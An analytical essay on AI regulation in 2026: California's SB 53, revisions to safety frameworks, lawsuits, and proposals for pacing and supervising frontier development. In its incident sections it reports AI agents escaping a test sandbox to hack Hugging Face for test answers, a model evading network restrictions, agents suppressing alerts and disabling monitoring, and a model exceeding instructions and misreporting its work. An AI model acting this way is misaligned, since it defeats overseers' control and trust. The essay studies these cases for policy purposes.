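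Most safety frameworks would exist without SB 53, which at most makes them harder to abandon. The law's own text describes publishing them as already an industry practice. Twelve companies published frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024. Several developers expanded theirs in 2025 to cover manipulation and models that copy themselves, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

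Changes to the frameworks' contents are a better test. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as AI that substantially accelerated research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rate between 2020 and 2024. The new version dropped the number and the dates, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

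Zhu also checked whether readers could learn what had changed from the developer's own announcement or changelog. Eight revisions came with such an account. For 64% of the material changes in those revisions, the account left out the commitment, the direction in which it had moved, or both. This was true of 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. For 30% of all the material changes, the account did not mention even the kind of commitment involved.

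Language models did most of the coding in Zhu's study, and no human apart from Zhu checked it independently. Other models classified some announcements differently as clear or partial, but this changed the overall figures by only a few points. The 75% figure also leaves out 173 new commitments. Together with the strengthened commitments, these slightly outnumber the weakened ones. That doesn't mean the frameworks became stricter, because the count gives a promise to hold a meeting the same weight as a promise to halt training.

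SB 53 doesn't seem to have made revisions easier to follow. In the eight revisions where developers gave an account of what changed, they left 60% of changes unidentified in the three before the law took effect and 67% in the five after. Among changes to existing commitments, the share that weakened them fell slightly, from 78% to 72%. New commitments rose from 26% of all changes to 46%, but about half of those made after the law took effect came from one revision by Meta. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law caused any of these differences.

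Anthropic provides the clearest sign that disclosure law has had an effect. Its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 promises to justify any material update within 30 days, in words that closely follow SB 53. Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen that wording without the law. But it no longer makes the first three versions of the document public, so readers can't check its list of changes against them.

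xAI gave no account of its June 2026 revision, in which Zhu counted 44 material changes, 24 of them for the worse. If xAI meets the law's thresholds and the revision as a whole was a "material modification", the lack of a published justification could be a breach. SB 53 doesn't define that phrase, which leaves a developer room to argue.

Developers also loosened some of their most demanding promises. The Future of Life Institute's latest twice-yearly review of nine leading AI companies found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if a model approached certain limits, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 allows this as long as the developer publishes and explains the new version. The law may even encourage it, since a promise to pause carries more legal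 risk once a state can sue over it. However, commitments were already weakening before 2026, so competition alone may explain the change.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that developers often respond to public criticism from independent reviewers, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Disclosure laws help reviewers by keeping the documents available, but reviewers were also scoring voluntary frameworks.

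### The incident that SB 53 missed

An incident-reporting law might be expected to cover an event like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off its models' usual safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

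SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state that its models had stolen test answers, according to KQED. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the theft met none of these definitions. Another definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of its own staff, so the exclusion may not apply. Even then, the state would have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI, not merely broken through its defences.

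*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener considers the gap a mistake. The Code's deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the attack better, and OpenAI told the European Commission about the attack before going public.

Nobody outside the state government can count the reports that developers have filed under SB 53, because the law exempts those reports from public-records requests. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first public summary. That summary will combine and anonymise the incidents, so it may show whether any developers are reporting, but not which ones. The Attorney General must publish a similar summary of employees' reports from the same date.

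Much of what the public knows came from other sources. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it before OpenAI did. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI and other developers often disclosed later escapes weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only when independent researchers had found them. On 16 September, OpenAI adopted a policy of disclosing such incidents even when it was unsure of their significance. By then the Attorney General was investigating the company and the Commission had sent it formal questions. Both may have encouraged the new policy, as may the embarrassment of having others reveal its failures.

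The attack also changed what OpenAI asked of lawmakers. On 22 August it proposed that SB 53 explicitly require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, and to maintain cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* describes this as a reversal by a company that had opposed the law. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* is more cautious, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom warned about conflicting state rules without naming SB 53. OpenAI was already tightening its monitoring when it made the proposal, so the amendment would require less new work from OpenAI than from a competitor that had done nothing.

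### An alleged breach and a lawsuit

In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, claiming that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and said OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

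OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also had no definitive test for such independence and relied on proxy measures. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

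The dispute supports part of the argument for disclosure. A small group with no access to the model could identify a possible breach because OpenAI had published both its promise and its risk rating. OpenAI had published both kinds of document before SB 53, but under the law an inconsistency could lead to penalties as well as embarrassment. The dispute also shows that the Attorney General's task can be harder than it looks, because a developer that drafts its own rules can claim to know what they mean, and a court may still have to judge technical evidence.

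When California sued OpenAI on 16 November, it relied on older law. California alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a court order. The order may matter most because, unlike SB 53's fines, it could directly require OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models.

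Attorney General Rob Bonta used OpenAI's disclosures as evidence. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI had also told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Courts can use a developer's record, which supports the argument for disclosure, although much of this record came from voluntary publication and an investigation.

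The suit could also make developers less candid. OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the suit singled out one company over a problem every major developer had identified. A competitor that saw OpenAI's published failures used against it in a complaint might publish less. SB 53's confidentiality rules reduce this danger for incident reports, but they also keep those reports from researchers and investors. Bonta says that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

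### xAI's suit over training data

Developers may also try to overturn a disclosure duty. On 29 December 2025, xAI sued to block California's Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013), three days before it took effect. The law firm Goodwin (2026) explains that the act requires developers to post high-level summaries of the data behind any generative AI system they have released since January 2022. The summaries must cover 12 kinds of information.

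xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and forces it to speak, in violation of the First. In a commentary for LawAI, Sokhansanj calls the law modest on its face but warns that companies could use the same arguments against other transparency rules. A ruling that California can't compel developers to describe their data might also endanger its power to compel them to describe their risks. In April 2026, xAI brought a constitutional challenge to Colorado's AI law as well, as Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, notes.

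OpenAI and Anthropic posted the training data summaries instead of suing. This is better evidence of regulators' leverage than the companies' safety frameworks, since neither company had an established practice of publishing this information in the form the law requires. But a company can describe its data without changing how it trains a model. xAI signed the EU's safety chapter while fighting rules on data and copyright, which suggests that it objects less to disclosure in general than to disclosing things that competitors or copyright owners could use.

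### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model completed difficult tasks more reliably than its predecessor but was worse at staying within its instructions. In tests, it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

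This is what advocates of frameworks hope a developer will do, but Jain did not mention any law in the published explanation. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because businesses won't give an agent access to their systems if it exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did.

SB 53 probably did not cause OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. The law's duties concern catastrophic risk, and the reported faults were mostly about obedience and honesty in ordinary tasks. Earlier that month, OpenAI had announced that GPT-6 Astra, already on the market, had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A law about catastrophes seems to apply more directly to that model than to the one OpenAI withheld. At most, SB 53 made releasing a flawed model riskier for OpenAI, because the law prohibits misleading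 the public about any catastrophic risks the tests had revealed.

Other official pressure is a more plausible influence. In 2025, Bonta allowed OpenAI to restructure as a for-profit company only after it signed a binding safety agreement. The agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. By late September Bonta was also investigating the company. Executives who expected to explain their safety decisions to him had a good reason not to release a model that had failed its tests. But OpenAI had created a safety committee in 2024, so it might have reviewed the model in the same way without the agreement.

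An incident inside the company may have mattered more than either. On 20 September, eight days before the announcement, an OpenAI research model got around network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added further precautions. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, but the incident would have made any company more nervous about agents that exceed their limits.

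The halt is also stronger evidence of restraint in development than the cancelled launch. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra but planned to find out why it had got worse and to keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The minutes of OpenAI's safety committee could show whether anyone mentioned the Attorney General, the Commission or a legal duty before the decision.

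### Whether disclosure becomes box-ticking

Critics of disclosure laws fear that developers will produce the required documents and carry on as before. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI, found only partial or vague agreement with them, and questioned whether disclosure is an adequate answer to catastrophic risk. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law asks companies to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it.

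Zhu connects the pattern in the frameworks to an old idea in sociology, that organisations show outsiders a formal structure while their actual work differs from it. Such an organisation would publicise the safeguards it adds and say little about those it loosens, as developers did. Zhu doesn't infer that they meant to mislead anyone, because the people who write a changelog may care most about what is new, but readers get the same misleading impression either way.

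Defenders reply that disclosure is only a beginning. Brookings describes California's approach as starting with transparency and collecting the evidence needed for later regulation. Wiener's office announced the disclosure duties in July 2025 with the phrase "trust, but verify", in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Midas Project needed published frameworks to accuse OpenAI of breaking one, and Zhu needed them to count the weakened commitments. Disclosure also gives lawmakers a better idea of what to ask for next.

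This reply is persuasive about learning, but verification is still weak. SB 53 requires a developer to say how far outside evaluators took part, so "not at all" is a lawful answer. OpenAI's earlier framework committed it to continue enabling outside research and government access to its models. The later version made third-party evaluation discretionary, a change that its changelog didn't mention and that SB 53 would not have prevented.

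Better drafting could fix some of these problems. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it became stronger or weaker. Publishing a marked-up copy of the text would meet most of this requirement with very little effort. Anthropic already does this for many of its revisions, but not for its largest, which loosened several commitments. The AI Office receives every update from the Code's signatories, so it could already make the same comparison without a new law.

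Even a complete list of changes wouldn't stop a developer from lowering its standards. In September, Wiener and the legislators who wrote similar laws in New York and Illinois asked the leading developers to agree on a common pace of development and let independent parties verify it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They expected the technology to advance faster than governments could act. Illinois had already gone further than California that year by passing a law that requires outside safety auditors to check whether a developer's conduct matches its documents.

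## Proposals for closer supervision and approval before release

Employees of leading AI companies had made a similar request before Wiener and his colleagues asked for a common pace of development. In July 2026, more than 1,300 of them, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors.

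Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the call on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI was drastically speeding up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable group of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every frontier company, setting common limits for developers in democracies, and seeking wider international agreement.

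Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump did not, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

### Why a rule for everyone can cost less than acting alone

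A company may want a rule that it would not adopt alone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that each developer can slow its own work but not its rivals' work.

Suppose two equal developers, A and B, would each make $10 billion in profit next year if neither delayed its new model. A three-month delay costs a developer $1 billion in postponed sales. If only one of them delays, it also loses $3 billion of business to the other. But each delay gives engineers time to find faults, which reduces expected losses from an accident by $0.8 billion for each company. Both benefit because an accident at one would also damage trust in the other. The table shows their profits in billions of dollars.

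| | B waits | B doesn't wait |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 10.6, B 10.6 | A 6.8, B 13.8 |
| A doesn't wait | A 13.8, B 6.8 | A 10, B 10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers earn $0.6 billion more if both wait than if neither does, but a developer that waited alone would lose $3.2 billion. It therefore has good reason to refuse to wait alone and still ask for a law requiring both to wait.

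The law must also be hard to break. A company that cheated while the other waited would gain $3.2 billion, more than twice the highest EU fine Anthropic could face based on its projected 2026 turnover. If a foreign developer not covered by the law took more than $0.6 billion of business from each company during the delay, both companies would be better off without it.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that when a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic bars its use in research on later models for 14 days, and that Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic would thus accept a wait four to six times as long if its rivals had to wait too, though a long wait is also easier to propose than to carry out.

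Anthropic has postponed the pre-training of its next model on its own by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### Amodei's plan for a law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The law would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five elements:

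1. Developers assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators get access similar to an employee's.
4. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
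5. An agency such as CAISI sets capability thresholds, which developers can't pass without matching improvements in safety.

Most rules on release leave research alone, but the waiting period in the fourth element would slow it directly. Suppose research goes k times as fast with the new model as without it. During a wait of w days, staff continue at the old speed, so the wait delays the next model by

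w × (1 − 1/k)

A 90-day wait sets a developer back 45 days if the new model doubles the speed of research, and 81 days if it makes research ten times as fast. The rule therefore delays developers most when AI is speeding up AI development the most, which is also when people have the least time to check each new model.

A developer could evade the wait by splitting one large advance into several small ones, none of which counts as "much more capable". It could also describe ordinary research as safety work. Outsiders can't see which model an engineer is using, so enforcement would depend on the evaluators inside the company.

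Some critics consider the plan far too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Companies that violated it could be broken up and their executives could face decades in prison, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. These sanctions respond to the view that penalties are too small, but regulators would still have to decide when a model becomes superintelligent.

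### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal on the same day as Amodei. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that they called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate.

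A limit needs a unit of measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2. Perplexity appeals to regulators because they could calculate it with few resources, using texts the developer hasn't seen.

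Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised the idea on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This can make a model better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a developer at its perplexity limit could keep increasing the abilities that worry regulators most.

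### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Freedom Bunker reports a fuller version of the argument from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up. He said that regulating companies that can afford large legal teams would let them write the rules and keep others out. He also objected that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials who could shut a model down.

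Anthropic has a lot to gain if the current ranking of AI developers is frozen. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed in September that the company was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower one. Anthropic has also asked for less in its lobbying than Amodei has in his essays. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bipartisan bill already before Congress and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent.

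The November plan would restrict Anthropic at least as much as its competitors, which answers Sacks's criticism. It would exempt smaller companies, set a federal minimum that states could exceed, and keep developers liable for harm. If the waiting period applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's voluntary version does, a company that was catching up wouldn't have to wait, and the leader would lose part of its advantage.

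This answer depends on the law's final wording. A start-up that reached the frontier would face the same duties as Anthropic with less money to meet them, and the thresholds could favor whichever company helped write them. No version has passed yet, so the charge of regulatory capture is still a prediction. Legislators could reduce the risk by having people with no stake in the industry set the thresholds. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to dismiss, since CAISI's staff already report to the White House.

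### Rules that attach to the company

Most existing rules apply to models based on the computing power used to train them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies instead, once their yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount.

They use OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, to explain why thresholds for models fail. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and its answers improved when it had more time. It outperformed other frontier models in mathematics and programming, although it was not the massive model many people had predicted. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also beat many frontier models and almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

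It is also unclear which operations should count toward the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a regulator should include the computing used to produce artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers restarted. If a regulated model designs a more efficient successor that stays below the threshold, lawmakers would have to decide whether the successor counts.

A company's total spending is easier to establish from its accounts, and rules based on it can cover everything the company does, including training, internal use and the protection of research secrets. This mainly addresses the premise about enforcement capacity, because officials would have to watch only the five to ten American firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan consider relevant and wouldn't have to argue about the status of every model.

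Regulating companies based on how much they spend fails if a company with a modest budget builds something dangerous, which becomes more likely as training gets cheaper. A developer could also avoid the rules by splitting its spending across several firms, unless the law counts them together. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the regulated companies would have to do, so choosing which companies to regulate doesn't by itself give a regulator any power.

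Democratic congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to have a charter to operate, as national banks do. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release.

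The law would make AI companies depend on a regulator in the way banks do, so Koonin's argument that they don't would no longer hold. But the charter would come up for renewal only every ten years, and officials might never dare to refuse it because that would close a whole company. Leaving the largest companies to Congress would also give them a strong reason to lobby its members. The proposal is a framework that hasn't been introduced as a bill, and it doesn't yet define an AI company.

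### Supervisors and evaluators inside the company

A regulator learns little from an annual audit of a company that changes its models every few weeks. Bank supervisors avoid this problem by monitoring one institution continuously. They read its internal reports, question its staff and decide for themselves what to examine next. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American banking groups.

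Supervision on that scale would need 150 to 200 people for the ten or so developers that received the European Commission's safety questions, roughly four or five times the staff of the AI Office's safety unit. That is still a small number for a government, and the companies could pay for the supervision through fees, as banks often do.

Continuous supervision makes detection more likely because a developer can't prepare for one predictable inspection. It also covers training and internal use, where outsiders might not otherwise know that a decision is being made. However, supervisors still depend on employees to select and explain much of the information. After years of daily contact, they may also come to share the company's outlook or hope to work there. Rotating supervisors, as the NRC does with its nuclear inspectors, would reduce this danger, but each move would waste the supervisor's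 knowledge of a particular company.

Amodei's embedded evaluators would come from independent organisations such as METR instead of the government. They would check whether a company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this in September and has since begun working with such evaluators. Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Senator Adam Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require monitors at every company.

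Evaluators with employee-level access can still miss problems. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from their agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure and eventually found four incidents. If each incident appeared in a single transcript, an evaluator who read 1,000 at random would have had less than a 3% chance of seeing any of them. Evaluators therefore need the tools and time to search all of a company's records.

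Embedded evaluators also need an official who can act on their findings. Evaluators without legal powers can warn or publish but can't stop a release, and those the developer pays may hesitate even to publish. Without such an official, embedded evaluators improve access and skill but not power and willingness, the other two parts of enforcement capacity.

### A person who can stop a release

Rosenbacke and colleagues focus on which individuals inside a company can stop a training run, a release or an agent that is already working, and who is accountable for letting it go ahead. They propose that the company record each important decision before acting on it, including the evidence, any objections and the name of the person who decided. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary.

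This would hold individuals responsible, which fines on a company do not. Jayapal's framework would go further by requiring executives to sign safety certifications every three months under penalty of perjury. It would also require each company to have an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board.

Naming a responsible person achieves little if nothing happens after a bad decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that the record is then only for show, and that a power to stop cannot be relied on if nobody has used or tested it. They also recognise that punishing bad outcomes can distort behaviour, as when a surgeon refuses the sickest patients to protect a good survival rate. They would judge the person on whether they responded properly to warnings, even if the decision turned out badly.

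They ask companies to begin by publishing who holds these powers, how long they spend building a model, and how long they spend checking it. A company can do this alone because publishing these facts reveals no technical secrets and delays nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues base their case for starting small on a study of fifty older safeguards, almost all of which began as a single rule adopted by one party. But the safeguards they describe, such as football referees and automatic halts in share trading, all lasted, so these examples can't show how many other small beginnings failed.

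### Approval before release

Some proposals would give an AI regulator the FDA's power to keep a product off the market until its maker has produced the required evidence. This answers the premise about penalties and part of the premise about capacity, but it raises compliance costs. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* favours licences for all frontier models, based on audits by approved independent agencies.

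The weakness of requiring approval is that the regulator must make a decision on every model. If ten developers each released four models a year, it would have to make one about every nine days. An understaffed regulator would have to approve models without examining them properly or let a backlog grow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a testing gate run by CAISI would likewise restrain developers only as far as the centre's staffing allowed. It adds that, with about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

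The Trump administration has considered something closer to self-regulation. In July, Bloomberg reported that the administration might create a watchdog modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Such a body could hire engineers at industry salaries, but the companies it oversaw might also fund it.

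Approval at release also leaves training and internal use unchecked. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the research institute MIRI, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, criticises a Senate bill for not requiring companies to tell the government before they train a model or use it internally. A strict release rule might make this gap more dangerous, because a developer that couldn't sell a model could still use it to build the next one.

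### Safeguards that grow with internal use

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a scheme for internal use based on the safety reserves that banks must hold. Riskier models would need stronger safeguards, such as isolation from the network, restricted tools or an independent audit. One measure of a model's risk is

ECAR = C × A × R

ECAR stands for "effective compute-at-risk". C is the computing power used in training, A is how independently the model can act, and R is how many systems and people it can affect. A and R range from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models.

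Another measure counts the hours that experts spend trying to make the model misbehave, adjusted for their independence and access. With Mehta's provisional multipliers, 1,000 hours from a fully independent tester count in full if the tester has access to the model's weights, but count as 200 if the tester has only the public interface. A developer would therefore gain more from giving outsiders real access than from paying for extra superficial tests.

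These scores would tighten safeguards automatically, so officials wouldn't have to argue for them each time a model improved. But R can change faster than anyone can recalculate it. Suppose a model has a C of 100 and an A of 0.8, and its isolated test environment keeps R at 0.01, giving a score of 0.8. If the model escapes and R rises to 0.5, the score rises fiftyfold to 40. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated in July. Mehta would set a minimum R for very capable models, which helps only if the minimum is high enough to allow for an escape.

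A more modest House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how much research on later models AI systems carry out. This would give officials information they now lack.

### Rewards where mandates can't pass

In April 2026, when Congress seemed unlikely to impose any rules, *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposed paying developers to invest in safety. Its proposals include tax credits for safety research, preference in government contracts, a tax reduction for customers who buy certified AI services, and a presidential medal. These incentives avoid the problems of industry influence and national rivalry, since companies rarely lobby against receiving money and a subsidy doesn't slow the country down.

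Arbel's main precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which offered drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. The companies already had money, but the credit changed how they spent it. He thinks AI developers have a similar problem with how they allocate resources, and cites OpenAI, which promised a safety team 20% of its computing power but gave it only 1% to 2%.

The customers' tax reduction could also influence foreign developers, who would need the American certificate to compete on price. Korean and Japanese manufacturers similarly redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency credits.

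The size of the rewards limits their effect. A 20% tax credit on $500 million of safety research would be worth $100 million, which Anthropic took in about every 13 hours in the third quarter of 2026. That might persuade a research director to assign another team to safety, but it wouldn't pay for a three-month delay. Companies could also relabel ordinary research as safety research, since models often score better on safety tests just by being more capable. Arbel would use audits to prevent this and thinks prestige is harder to fake than a tax claim. Rewards can still only lower the cost of caution, and a developer that prefers to move quickly can decline them.

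### Three proposals before Congress

Three proposals for frontier AI were circulating in Congress at the start of December. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte. She announced a revision on 19 November, which Obernolte is not formally backing. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy.

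According to Hashim and colleagues, all three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. That is a big change from September, when Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that combined the power to block unsafe models with limits on state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

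| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, with CAISI able to limit the pace of development |
| What officials can block | Development or release that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Any release without approval | Models that are unacceptably dangerous |
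| Consequences for the developer | Civil or criminal penalties for disobeying an order | No release without a licence | Civil penalties, and liability for models' unintended actions against others |
| When control begins | When catastrophe is imminent | Before release | Before internal use or release |

The FRONTIER Act's entries on blocking and penalties come from the July version, as WLRN described it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), that version combined a model threshold of 10^26 operations with higher tiers based on a company's AI spending over the previous 36 months. It would therefore have used part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

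Under the July FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would compete for work, and the government could revoke the licence of any that proved unreliable. If developers chose their own verifiers, they might prefer lenient ones. Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent. Officials who must wait for an emergency may have very little time to prove that one exists.

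The MONITOR Act would give regulators the simplest form of leverage, since a developer couldn't sell a model without approval. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official. The approval requirement applies to release, so the act would affect training and internal use only indirectly.

The SAFE AI Act would intervene the most in development. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, and CAISI could require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow or the resources they put into building new models. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. Jacobs described the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,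 2026).

Its weakest point is timing. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the law in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. Amodei warned in September about agents that might exist within a year.

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Anthropic's profit was about $28 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, based on its adjusted margin, so the maximum fine would exceed the profit from any model that brought in less than about 70%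 of the company's sales.

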